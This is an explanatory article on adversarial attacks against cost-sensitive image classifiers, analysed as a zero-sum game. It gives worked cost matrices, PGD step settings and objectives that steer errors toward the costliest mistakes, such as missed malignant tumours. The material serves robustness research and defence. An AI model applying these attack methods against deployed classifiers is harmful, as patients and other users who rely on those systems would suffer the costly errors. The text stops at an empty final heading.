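# Attacks on cost-sensitive classifiers, analysed as a zero-sum game between attacker and defender

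## What are cost-sensitive classifiers, adversarial examples and zero-sum games?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A spam filter is a classifier, and so is a neural network that labels tissue scans "benign" or "malignant". A cost-sensitive classifier weighs its possible mistakes by the harm they do and outputs the class with the lowest expected harm, which may not be the most likely class. An attacker who can tamper with the inputs can try to cause either as many mistakes as possible or the most harmful ones. The best attack depends on how the defender turns probabilities into predictions, and vice versa. If every unit of harm to the defender counts as a unit of gain for the attacker, the contest is a zero-sum game, and game theory can be used to work out how each side should play.

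The three subjects developed separately. John von Neumann proved the central theorem on zero-sum games in 1928, the usual account of cost-sensitive decisions dates from 2001, and research on adversarial examples in neural networks grew rapidly after 2013. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack, 2019), a RAND Corporation study, combines the three.

### The cost matrix and the least-cost rule

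*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from a cost matrix, a table with one row for each predicted class and one column for each true class. The entry C(A, B) is the cost of predicting class A when the true class is B. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal and usually have a cost of zero. Elkan allows costs to be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness.

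Here is a cost matrix for a screening programme:

| | truly benign | truly malignant |
|---|---|---|
| **predict benign** | 0 | 200 |
| **predict malignant** | 5 | 0 |

(The 200 and the 5 are values that the RAND study used for two kinds of error. Its authors picked them as plausible; they did not get them from a clinic.)

A classifier rarely knows the true class. What it has is a probability p(B | x) for each class B, given the input x. So the expected cost of predicting A is an average over the classes that might be true, each weighted by its probability:

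expected cost of A = sum over all B of C(A, B) × p(B | x)

The minimum-cost prediction is the class for which this number is smallest. The more familiar maximum-probability prediction is the class with the largest p(B | x), regardless of the costs.

With two classes the rule boils down to a threshold. Write p for the probability that the tumour is malignant. Predicting "benign" costs 200 if the tumour is malignant and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 200p. Predicting "malignant" costs 5 if the tumour is benign, so its expected cost is 5(1 − p). "Benign" is the cheaper answer when

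200p < 5(1 − p), that is, when p < 5/205, or about 2.4%.

The minimum-cost prediction is "malignant" whenever the probability of malignancy is above that threshold, even if the tumour is very likely harmless. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the general threshold as FP/(FP + FN), where FP is the cost of a false positive (a false alarm) and FN the cost of a false negative (a miss). If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is one half and the minimum-cost prediction is also the most probable class.

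The gap between the two rules can be large. Suppose a thousand patients each have a 10% probability of malignancy, and suppose the probabilities are right. The maximum-probability rule labels all thousand benign. It gets 900 right and misses 100 tumours, for a total cost of 20,000. The minimum-cost rule labels all thousand malignant. It gets 100 right and raises 900 false alarms, for a total of 4,500. So a classifier with 10% accuracy does less than a quarter of the harm of one with 90% accuracy. (A real programme would have patients spread over many probabilities, and the contrast would be milder.)

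Elkan requires that labelling an example wrongly always cost more than labelling it correctly. Otherwise the classifier may as well ignore its input. If missing a tumour cost nothing, for example, predicting "benign" would minimise the expected cost for every scan. Multiplying every entry in the cost matrix by the same positive number doesn't change the predictions, so a clinic only needs to choose the ratio of the two costs, here 40 to 1. Ling and Sheng add that adding a constant to a whole column doesn't change the predictions either, because it changes the expected cost of every prediction by the same amount. Each column's diagonal entry can therefore be subtracted from the whole column, which puts zeros on the diagonal without affecting the predictions.

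A cost matrix can lead to the right decisions and still give the wrong totals. Elkan's example is a public dataset of German loan applicants, which came with a matrix that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But a bank that refuses a loan ends up with the same money whoever the applicant was. Suppose a bank has four applicants, one for each cell of the matrix. It loses 5 on the loan to the defaulter, earns 1 on the loan to the good borrower and breaks even on the two refusals, so it is down 4. Had it lent to four good borrowers, it would be up 4. The difference is 8, but under the matrix it is 6. The lending decisions are still right because the faulty matrix differs from a sound one only by a constant in the "good customer" column. The error affects comparisons between groups with different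 shares of good and bad customers. An attacker who alters an image of a tumour doesn't change what kind of tumour it is, so a comparison of several attacks on the same set of images avoids the problem.

One way to make a classifier cost-sensitive is to change the training data. With costs of 200 and 5, that means keeping every malignant example and one in forty of the benign ones, so that an ordinary threshold of one half is equivalent to the 2.4% threshold. Elkan argues that resampling this way has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, and recommends training on the unaltered data and then applying the least-cost rule to the predicted probabilities. Hartnett and colleagues do the same with neural networks, applying the costs as a last processing step without changing the network.

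The least-cost rule therefore depends heavily on accurate probabilities. If the model estimates the probability of malignancy at 2% when the correct figure is 4%, the rule outputs "benign", which has a true expected cost of 8, when "malignant" would have cost 4.8. An error of two percentage points would rarely change the prediction of a classifier that picks the more probable of two classes.

### Three classes: the probability simplex

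With three classes, one threshold is no longer enough, and a picture helps. The three probabilities p1, p2 and p3 add up to one, so each possible set of them corresponds to a point in a triangle. Mathematicians call this triangle the probability simplex. Each corner stands for certainty about one class, and the centre stands for complete indecision, with a third on each class. (A thousand classes need a simplex with 999 dimensions, which nobody can draw, but the reasoning carries over.)

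A prediction rule cuts the triangle into cells, one for each class. Under maximum-probability prediction the three cells are equal in size and meet at the centre. To show what costs do to this picture, the RAND study uses the following matrix, in which class 3 is the one that is expensive to miss:

| | truly 1 | truly 2 | truly 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **predict 1** | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| **predict 2** | 1 | 0 | 10 |
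| **predict 3** | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The rows of the matrix give expected costs of p2 + 10·p3 for predicting class 1, p1 + 10·p3 for class 2, and 3·(p1 + p2) for class 3. Two cells meet where their expected costs are equal. The line between classes 1 and 2 stays at p1 = p2, since the costs are symmetric in those two classes. The boundary of class 3 moves so that all three cells meet where p1 and p2 are 40% each and p3 is 20%, and the cell of class 3 grows from a third of the triangle to eight thirteenths, about 62%.

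Suppose an input has probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% for classes 1, 2 and 3. The expected cost is 2.75 for predicting class 1, 3 for class 2 and 2.25 for class 3, so the minimum-cost prediction is class 3, even though class 1 is twice as likely.

The costs move the boundaries between cells. Someone who tampers with the input instead moves the point across the triangle, and the prediction changes once the point crosses a fixed boundary into another cell.

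### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. An altered image usually looks the same to a human. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to attacks on spam filters in 2004 and to earlier theoretical work from 1988. In 2013, research groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an effective way to make such inputs by gradient optimisation. Szegedy's group showed that image-recognition networks were easy to fool. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the classifier should give, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

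"Slightly" needs a definition, because otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) begins by fixing a set of allowed alterations around each input. For images, the usual choice is to let every pixel change by at most a small amount, ε (epsilon). This set is called an ℓ∞ ball, though it is shaped like a box, because each pixel can independently take any value from ε below its original value to ε above it. The attack is then an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the alteration inside the box that makes a chosen number, the objective, as large as possible. For an untargeted attack, the objective is normally the network's loss on the true label, which grows as the network gives that label less probability.

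Trying every alteration is out of the question. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them, and the box around it has 2 to the power of 784 corners. The standard way of searching it is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, runs it on small pictures of clothing with pixel values between 0 and 1. In one of the settings ε is 0.1 and the step size, written α (alpha), is a quarter of that, 0.025. The attack goes as follows:

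1. Start from a random point in the box, by adding a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels. This gives one number per pixel, which shows whether brightening that pixel a little would raise the objective or lower it, and how strongly.
3. Keep only the sign of each number. Move every pixel by 0.025, up if its sign is positive and down if it is negative.
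4. Project: put any pixel that has left its interval back at the nearest end of it. Also clip any value below 0 or above 1, since no such brightness exists.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after 20 rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and ℓ for the objective, one round is

new x = Π[ x + α · sign(gradient of ℓ at x) ].

For example, a pixel whose original value is 0.50 may range from 0.40 to 0.60. If the random start puts it at 0.58 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 0.605 and the projection brings it back to 0.60. If the gradient then turns negative because the other pixels have changed, the next step takes it to 0.575.

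Step 3 can discard the size of the gradient because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Changing one pixel does not reduce how far another can change. Over a small enough step, the objective is almost linear, so the best choice is to change every pixel as much as allowed in the direction that helps. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, does this in a single step of size ε. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each, so it can follow the objective where it curves.

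(The name is a little unfortunate. As *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) points out, the attacker is climbing, and the word "descent" has stuck all the same. Descending on the negative of the loss comes to the same thing.)

PGD works with any objective that has a usable gradient. An attacker who cares about costs can therefore use PGD with a cost-based objective, as the RAND study does.

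To test how well PGD searches, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around a single image and let each run continue until the loss levelled off. The runs ended in many different places in the box, but at very similar values of the loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they granted that such a search might miss isolated points with much higher loss. Sources differ on how many steps are needed. Durgule found that the loss on a small network levelled off within 20 steps, whereas *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) puts the upper limit for a strong attack at thousands of iterations in some cases. Durgule and NIST both warn that some defences obscure the gradients without removing the weakness, so PGD can fail even when adversarial examples exist, and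 a failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

The attacker needs the network to compute its gradients, and in a white-box attack the attacker has it. NIST defines the term broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the defending network but may be able to send it inputs and see its answers. The attacker can then estimate gradients from those answers, or run PGD on a different network and hope that the result also fools the defending one. It often does, since different networks tend to learn overlapping boundaries. The black-box attacks in the RAND study are transferred from another network in this way.

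The box of allowed alterations is not a realistic model of what attackers do. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made without optimisation, by cropping, masking or blurring images. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge this sort of criticism but keep the box because it is mathematically convenient and they consider the question of costs separate.

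Mądry and colleagues also modelled the defender. The attacker looks for the alteration that maximises the loss, and the defender trains the network to minimise this maximum loss on average. Because the two sides have opposing goals for the same quantity, this is very nearly a zero-sum game, except that both choose from a continuum (all alterations in the box, all settings of the network's parameters) and the attacker moves second, after seeing the trained network.

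### Finite zero-sum games

In a finite zero-sum game, each of two players has a finite list of options and picks one without seeing the other's pick, and whatever one gains the other loses. A table called the payoff matrix describes the whole game. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) gives the standard theory, and a small invented example can illustrate its terms.

Suppose a defender can run a classifier under a lenient rule or a cautious one, and an attacker can use a quick attack or a slow one. Each entry in the payoff matrix is the average cost per image for one combination of rule and attack, which the attacker wants to be high and the defender wants to be low.

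| | quick attack | slow attack |
|---|---|---|
| **lenient rule** | 2 | 7 |
| **cautious rule** | 3 | 4 |

A best response is the option that does best against a given choice by the other side. Against the quick attack, the defender's best response is the lenient rule (2 is less than 3). Against the slow attack it is the cautious rule (4 is less than 7). The attacker's best response is the slow attack in both rows. An option that is best whatever the other side does is a dominant strategy, so the slow attack is dominant for the attacker, and the defender has no dominant strategy. (Elkan uses the same word the other way round. There, one row of a cost matrix "dominates" another if its costs are at least as high everywhere, and a sensible classifier never predicts the dominating class.)

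A defender who sees that the slow attack is dominant should expect it and choose the cautious rule. The cautious rule and the slow attack form a Nash equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. If the attacker switched to the quick attack, the cost would fall from 4 to 3. If the defender switched to the lenient rule, it would rise from 4 to 7.

The players can also reach the same cell without guessing what the opponent will do. The defender finds the largest possible loss under each rule, 7 for the lenient and 4 for the cautious, and chooses the cautious rule. The attacker finds the smallest possible gain from each attack, 2 for the quick and 4 for the slow, and chooses the slow attack. The defender can thus guarantee losing at most 4, and the attacker can guarantee gaining at least 4. Because these two amounts are equal, 4 is the value of the game.

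They don't always meet. Change one entry, so that the quick attack does 9 against the cautious rule instead of 3:

| | quick attack | slow attack |
|---|---|---|
| **lenient rule** | 2 | 7 |
| **cautious rule** | 9 | 4 |

Now the best responses form a cycle, so no cell is an equilibrium. The attacker's best response to the lenient rule is the slow attack, and the defender's best response to the slow attack is the cautious rule. The attacker then does best with the quick attack, to which the defender's best response is the lenient rule. By sticking to one option, the defender can guarantee only that the cost is at most 7, and the attacker can guarantee only that it is at least 4.

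Both players can do better by choosing at random. Choosing among the options with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy, while always playing the same option is a pure strategy. Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin for each image to choose between the lenient and cautious rules. The quick attack then yields (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5 on average and the slow attack yields (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5, so the defender loses 5.5 on average whatever the attacker does. If the attacker uses the quick attack 30% of the time, the average yield is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.5 against the lenient rule and 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5 against the cautious rule. The attacker can therefore guarantee the same average that the defender can limit the loss to, so the value of the game is 5.5. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

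To find such a mixture, a player chooses the probabilities that make the opponent indifferent between their options. If the defender uses the lenient rule with probability q, the attacker is indifferent when 2q + 9(1 − q) = 7q + 4(1 − q), which gives q = 1/2. In larger games, some options may have zero probability, and the calculation becomes a linear programme.

The guarantees meet in this example because of von Neumann's minimax theorem. Under the theorem, every finite zero-sum game has a value V: the attacker has a strategy, possibly mixed, that gains at least V on average whatever the defender does, and the defender has one that loses at most V on average whatever the attacker does. This was not obvious at the time. *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* recounts that the mathematician Émile Borel suspected some games might have no value even with mixed strategies. Karlin and Peres prove that a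 pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game exactly when the attacker's strategy guarantees an average gain of at least V and the defender's guarantees an average loss of at most V. So all equilibria of a game give the same average payoff, even if there are several.

The theorem applies only when the list of options is finite, and some games with infinitely many options have no value. Limiting the game to a few named attacks and a few named prediction rules therefore guarantees that it has a value, but that value holds only for the options on the list.

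### Two meanings of "cost"

The literature uses the word "cost" for two different things. A cost-sensitive classifier minimises the harm done by wrong labels, which is measured by the entries of a cost matrix. In work on attacks, "cost" can also mean the resources the attacker uses. *Stop Walking in Circles!* weighs "attack cost", measured in computing time, against attack strength. For black-box attacks the usual measure is the number of queries to the model, and NIST notes that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Machine learning in general also uses the word in several senses. Ling and Sheng repeat a list that includes the costs of acquiring data, of computation and of human-computer interaction, along with the cost of misclassification, which they single out as the most important. A "cost-sensitive attack" could therefore be one that causes especially harmful errors or one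 that needs few resources to run.

In the RAND study, the payoffs contain only the harm. The attacker's means enter as limits, namely the size of the box and the number of PGD steps, and any attack within those limits carries no penalty. Subtracting the attacker's computing time from its payoff would break the zero-sum structure, because that time is not a gain to the defender. Suppose that, in the first of the two games above, the computing time for the slow attack reduces the attacker's payoff by 2. Against the cautious rule, the attacker now nets 2 from the slow attack and 3 from the quick one, and so prefers the quick one. Against the quick attack, the defender prefers the lenient rule. Against the lenient rule, the attacker prefers the slow attack, which nets 5 compared with 2 for the quick one. Against the slow attack, the defender prefers the cautious rule again. The game therefore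 no longer has an equilibrium in pure strategies, even though the harms are unchanged.

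## How does an attacker aim for costly errors instead of many errors?

The RAND study divides the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into 900 insensitive and 100 sensitive ones. As in the screening example, labelling a sensitive image as insensitive costs 200, and the reverse costs 5. Confusing two sensitive classes costs 2, and confusing two insensitive ones costs 1. An attacker who seeks the highest total cost therefore gains as much from one missed sensitive image as from 200 mix-ups among the insensitive classes.

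The study compares three attacks. All three run PGD inside the same box of allowed alterations and differ only in the objective that PGD maximizes.

### The three objectives

In a targeted attack with a random label, the attacker draws a wrong label T at random and maximises

ℓ(x) = log p(T | x).

This number reaches its maximum, zero, when the model gives T a probability of 1.

The cost-targeted attack uses the same formula but sets T to the class with the highest cost C(T, y), where y is the true class. In the three-class matrix above, labelling a class 1 image as class 2 costs 1 and labelling it as class 3 costs 3, so the attacker targets class 3. A random draw would pick class 2 half the time.

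Hartnett and colleagues introduce the third objective, which they call the maximum minimum expected cost attack, or maxi-min attack for short:

ℓ(x) = min over A of [ sum over B of C(A, B) × p(B | x) ].

The bracketed term is the expected cost of predicting A. A minimum-cost defender picks the prediction with the lowest expected cost, so the attacker tries to raise that minimum.

To compare a single step of each attack, suppose the network gives the class-1 image probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The network's last layer produces a raw score for each class, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The attacker's software works out how the objective responds to each score and then traces those responses back through the network to the pixels. The tracing works the same way for every objective, so the attacks differ only in the push they give to the scores:

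| objective | score of class 1 | score of class 2 | score of class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **random target (class 2 drawn)** | −0.70 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| **cost-targeted (class 3)** | −0.70 | −0.20 | +0.90 |
| **maxi-min** | −0.84 | −0.04 | +0.88 |

For a targeted attack, the push on the target's score is 1 minus the target's probability, and the push on any other score is minus that class's probability. The maxi-min row uses the expected costs of predicting classes 1, 2 and 3, which are 1.2, 1.7 and 2.7. Class 1 has the lowest, so the objective for this step is the expected cost of predicting class 1, and the push on the score of class B is p(B) × [C(1, B) − 1.2]. Class 3 has only 10% of the probability, but C(1, 3) is 10, so raising its score increases the expected cost of predicting class 1 fastest.

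The cost-targeted and maxi-min steps are nearly the same at this point, but they differ once class 3 becomes the prediction with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the probabilities have reached 30%, 20% and 50%. The cost-targeted attacker keeps raising the score of class 3, because log p(3) can still increase. But class 3 now has the lowest expected cost, at 1.5, so the gradient of the maxi-min objective pushes the score of class 3 back down.

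The attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. All of them require the gradients of the defending network or a substitute. An attacker who picks a random target needs the true label only to avoid picking it by accident. A cost-targeted attacker needs the true label and the wrong label with the highest cost for that class, but not how much higher that cost is. A maxi-min attacker does not need the true label but needs the whole cost matrix, at least up to a common factor, because the size of every entry can affect the gradient. Hartnett and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the matrix and count this knowledge as part of what separates a white-box attack from a black-box one.

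### Corners and interior points

At its optimum, a targeted attack puts all the probability on one wrong class, which is a corner of the probability simplex. The maxi-min attack instead aims for an interior point where every prediction has the same expected cost. In the three-class example, this is the point where the cells meet.

The difference between raising expected cost and causing errors is clearest when every error costs 1. The expected cost of predicting A is then 1 − p(A), and the lowest expected cost is 1 minus the highest probability. To maximise it, the attacker has to spread the probability evenly across the classes, so each of a thousand classes would get 0.1%. With equal costs, then, the maxi-min attack makes the model as unsure as possible. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) studies a similar attack, the underconfidence attack, which lowers a model's confidence without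 changing its predicted label. An attacker can therefore get much of the way towards the maxi-min optimum without causing any errors.

Hartnett and colleagues expected an attacker who can reach the corner to do more damage there, because passing off class 3 as class 1 costs 10, whereas the expected cost where the three cells meet is 2.4. They add that PGD seldom solves its problem exactly, so the maxi-min attack might still do more damage in practice, as it did in their main comparison. The two costs are not quite comparable, though, because 2.4 is an average under the model's own probabilities after the attacker has distorted them, while 10 is the cost the defender actually incurs. The defender can also incur a cost of 10 at the meeting point, if the true class is 3 and the tie breaks towards class 1.

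An interior point of the simplex may well be easier to reach than a corner. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked a small network they had trained to classify handwritten digits. They altered images of digits to push the network towards equal probabilities for all ten classes, and images of letters, which were not in its training data, to push it towards certainty about one class. The first attack was easier. The two attacks started from different images, which limits the comparison, but the result fits the idea that a limited alteration gets closer to the middle of the simplex than to a corner.

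Some target classes are also harder to reach than others. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) ranks possible targets by how similar their meaning is to that of the true class, and treats the most similar as the easiest to reach. A cost-targeted attacker chooses a target for the harm it causes, however hard it is to reach. In the RAND study, the costly targets should be no easier or harder to reach than the rest, because the study shuffled the ImageNet labels before dividing them into sensitive and insensitive classes. In real applications, harm and difficulty may be related. If a malignant tumour looks much like a benign one, for example, the most harmful wrong label may also be one of the easiest to reach.

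### The cost expected and the cost paid

The maxi-min formula uses the model's probabilities in place of the true label. This makes sense for the defender, who doesn't know the true class and whose probabilities are roughly right on unaltered images. But the attacker makes those probabilities wrong, and the more wrong they are, the less the expected cost reflects the actual cost to the defender.

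If the earlier image, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, truly belongs to class 3, a minimum-cost defender predicts class 1 and incurs a cost of 10. This is already the worst possible mistake, so the attacker could do no better than to leave the image alone. But the maxi-min step doesn't depend on the true class, so it is the same as before and raises the score of class 3, the correct answer. If the attack ends at 38%, 37% and 25%, the lowest expected cost has risen from 1.2 to 2.25, which is the attack's objective. However, class 3 is now the prediction with the lowest expected cost, so the defender predicts correctly and incurs no cost.

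Such images aren't rare. The networks in the RAND study picked the right class for 62% to 68% of unaltered images, so roughly a third of the images start out with a wrong label. (Many of those errors will be cheap ones, and a maxi-min step may well make them costlier.)

Ignoring the true label is useful in some attacks. Someone who tampers with a stream of medical scans without being able to read them doesn't know the true labels. A targeted attacker in that position could treat the network's prediction on the unaltered scan as the truth, but would then inherit all of the network's mistakes. Other attackers benefit directly from changing the model's expectation. Arce and colleagues imagine a winery that reports slightly altered chemical measurements to a rating agency, so that the agency's model expects a bottle to be worth 3 when honest figures would have given about 1.4. The winery profits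 from the estimate regardless of the wine's actual quality. Similarly, if a hospital sent every scan with a high minimum expected cost to a specialist, a maxi-min attacker could overload the specialist. But the defender in the RAND study always outputs a label and incurs the cost of that label, so the attacker's gain there is the actual cost.

### Putting the true label back

A natural alternative averages the actual cost over the model's possible predictions. With y for the true class, the attacker would maximise

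ℓ(x) = sum over A of C(A, y) × p(A | x).

The defender's expected cost is calculated along a row of the cost matrix, with the prediction fixed and the true class uncertain, whereas the averaged cost is calculated down a column, with the true class fixed and the prediction uncertain. Hartnett and colleagues did not test this objective, so its effect on their results can only be inferred by analysis.

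Maximizing the averaged cost would repair the failure just described. If the true class is 3, the averaged cost is 10 × (p1 + p2), which is already 9 at the starting point. Following its gradient lowers the score of class 3 and raises the other two, so the attacker keeps the costly error instead of undoing it. The attacker also doesn't have to choose a single target class. For an image of class 1, the averaged cost equals p2 + 3·p3, so class 3 counts three times as much as class 2, but class 2 still counts if the attack can't reach class 3. When all errors cost 1, the averaged cost becomes 1 − p(y), the objective of an ordinary untargeted attack.

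Researchers have used this quantity, mostly on the defender's side. The closest match is *Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications* (Terzi, Susto and Chaudhari, 2019), which derives it from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass at the lowest total cost. The paper treats the predicted probabilities as mass to be moved to the true class, at a cost of C(A, y) per unit from class A. Because all the mass has the same destination, the total is the averaged cost. The paper then subtracts a term that grows with the entropy of the prediction (how evenly the probability is spread), so an attacker who maximises the result is drawn to corners and away from the interior points that the maxi-min objective favours. This term hinders the attacker when the network labels an image correctly and with near certainty, because the prediction starts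 close to the true class's corner and leaving it raises the entropy, which lowers the attacker's objective.

Terzi and colleagues did run this as an attack, by an attacker who knows the costs, but they used it to compare ways of training a network. They did not set it against a cost-targeted or maxi-min attack, so their results leave open which of these does the most damage. Their costs are also of a different sort. They measure how far apart two classes are in meaning, and the matrix is symmetric, so it can't express that missing a tumour is forty times worse than a false alarm. (*A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) likewise builds attacks around distances between classes.)

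Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, observe that someone attacking a banknote reader would target the large denominations. However, they use the averaged cost only in the defender's training loss, and make the altered images with standard attacks that ignore costs. Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, formulate the averaged cost as a training loss but argue against relying on it. A large network can fit its training images perfectly, so the probability of every wrong label is close to zero, and so is the averaged cost, whatever the individual costs are. They instead make one targeted example for each wrong label and weight it by the cost of that error. The objection doesn't apply to an attacker, who changes the image so that the network no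 longer fits it as well.

The averaged cost has a flaw of its own, however. It would equal the defender's actual average cost if the defender drew a label at random according to the model's probabilities, and no defender in the RAND study does that. Compare two places where an attack on an image of class 3 might end:

| probabilities of classes 1, 2, 3 | averaged cost | minimum-cost prediction | cost paid |
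|---|---|---|---|
| **40%, 39%, 21%** | 7.9 | class 3 | 0 |
| **70%, 8%, 22%** | 7.8 | class 1 | 10 |

An attacker who maximises the averaged cost would choose the first, where the attack fails, over the second, where it succeeds completely. (The entropy term would reverse this choice if its weight were large enough.)

### When a stand-in objective misleads

The attacker's real objective is C(A, y), where A is the label the defender outputs. This label changes only when the probabilities cross into another cell, so the objective's gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't climb it directly. The attacker therefore needs a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, which may assign the higher loss to the less costly of two images.

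Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues that the usual stand-ins for classification error fail both attacker and defender. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is an upper bound on the error, so a defender who makes it small also forces the error to be small. An attacker who maximises it has no such guarantee, because the bound can be huge while the error is zero. To put numbers on Robey's example, suppose there are a thousand classes, and one altered image leaves the true class at 0.11%, one other class at 0.09% and the rest at 0.1% each. A second altered image leaves the true class at 49.99% and one wrong class at 50.01%, so only this image is misclassified. The cross-entropy loss is about 6.8 for the first image and 0.7 for the second, so an attacker maximising the loss picks the first, which is still classified correctly.

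With equal costs, both cost-based objectives also rank these two images incorrectly. The averaged cost is 0.9989 for the first image and 0.5001 for the second, and the maxi-min objective is 0.9989 and 0.4999. A targeted attack ranks them correctly if it aims at the appropriate incorrect class, which is a point in favour of corners.

The defender suffers as well, because training on altered images that aren't real errors doesn't guarantee that the worst errors will become rarer. Robey blames this mismatch for robust overfitting, a known problem in which a network's resistance to attack on new images gets worse as training goes on. The proposed fix gives the two sides different objectives. The defender keeps minimising the upper bound. The attacker takes each wrong class in turn, maximises its margin (its score minus the true class's score), and keeps the attempt with the largest margin. A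 positive margin is always an error, so this objective never ranks a failed attack above a successful one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method matched AutoAttack, a state-of-the-art combination of four attacks, with far fewer steps. However, it needs a separate search for every wrong class.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) had already found that targeting the classes one by one beat PGD with a single fixed objective. A well-chosen objective does not guarantee a good search, however. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that a margin objective was the most reliable on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some networks. It also reports that switching between objectives during a run made the attack stronger than using any one throughout.

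Robey counts all errors alike, but the argument extends to costs. Against a defender that minimises expected cost, the attacker could run one search for each wrong label A, maximising the gap between the lowest expected cost among the other predictions and the expected cost of A. If the gap is positive, the defender outputs A. The attacker would then keep the successful attempt with the highest cost C(A, y). This might take 999 searches per image on ImageNet, but with the RAND study's cost matrix, one search is enough for the images that matter most, the sensitive ones. Every insensitive label costs 200 for these images, so the attacker can simply maximise the gap between the lowest expected cost among sensitive predictions and the lowest among insensitive ones.

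*Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) attacked the real measure of performance in tasks such as speech recognition. Hartnett and colleagues later wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody before them had designed attacks to maximise the cost directly, which may be true for classifiers with a cost matrix. *Houdini*'s objective multiplies the actual loss from a wrong answer by a smooth factor between 0 and 1, which grows as the wrong answer outscores the right one. The product never exceeds the actual loss, so it is a lower bound on that loss, as Robey recommends for attackers. Against a network that locates people's joints in photographs, the attack reduced the share of correctly placed joints to zero in about 100 iterations, whereas an attack on the training loss had not done so after 300.

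*Houdini* would come close to a cost-targeted attack if it were applied to a cost matrix. A correctly labelled image has a loss of zero, so the attacker must first choose a wrong label. The cost of that label multiplies the whole gradient, but PGD keeps only the gradient's signs, so the costs would affect only the choice of label.

The stand-ins in the RAND study affect only how the attacker alters the images. The researchers score the altered images by comparing the defender's output with the true label and looking up the cost in the matrix. A misleading objective therefore weakens the attack without making the measured payoff wrong, so the measured costs are a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve within the same box.

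## What does the cost matrix alone tell each side?

The cost matrix limits what each side can achieve even before anyone trains a network or alters an image. We can find these limits by treating the matrix as its own zero-sum game. The predictor picks a label and an opponent picks the true class, and neither sees the other's choice. The predictor then loses, and the opponent gains, the cost of giving that label to that class. The game has no image, so the predictor can use only the costs to choose a label.

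### Solving the three-class game

In the three-class matrix from the RAND study, confusing classes 1 and 2 costs 1, wrongly predicting class 3 costs 3, and missing class 3 costs 10. With pure strategies, the predictor can hold the cost to 3 by always outputting class 3. The opponent can't guarantee a cost above zero, because the predictor can match any class known in advance, so both sides need mixed strategies.

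The opponent chooses class probabilities that give all three labels the same expected cost. Classes 1 and 2 have symmetric costs, so each gets probability q, and class 3 gets the remaining 1 − 2q. The expected cost is then q + 10(1 − 2q) for outputting class 1 or class 2, and 3 × 2q for outputting class 3. These are equal when 25q = 10, so the opponent's best mix is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and every label has an expected cost of 2.4 against it.

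The predictor does the same with the columns. If it predicts labels 1 and 2 with probability r each, the average cost is r + 3(1 − 2r) when the true class is 1 or 2, and 10 × 2r when the true class is 3. The two costs are equal when 25r = 3, so r is 0.12 and the predictor's best mix is (0.12, 0.12, 0.76).

| predictor's strategy | truly 1 | truly 2 | truly 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **always 1** | 0 | 1 | 10 |
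| **always 2** | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| **always 3** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **12% label 1, 12% label 2, 76% label 3** | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The value of the game is therefore 2.4. The predictor outputs class 3 about three times in four because missing it has such a high cost. The opponent picks class 3 only one time in five, since picking it more often would let the predictor lower its expected cost by always outputting class 3.

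The opponent's mix is also the point where the three cells of the probability simplex meet, which is where the maxi-min attack tries to push the model. The two points match because both the attack and the opponent maximise the lowest expected cost, the attack over the model's probabilities and the opponent over the probabilities of the true classes. But the opponent in the matrix game draws the true class from that mix, whereas a maxi-min attacker changes only the model's probabilities.

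### The worst case as a maximum of entropy

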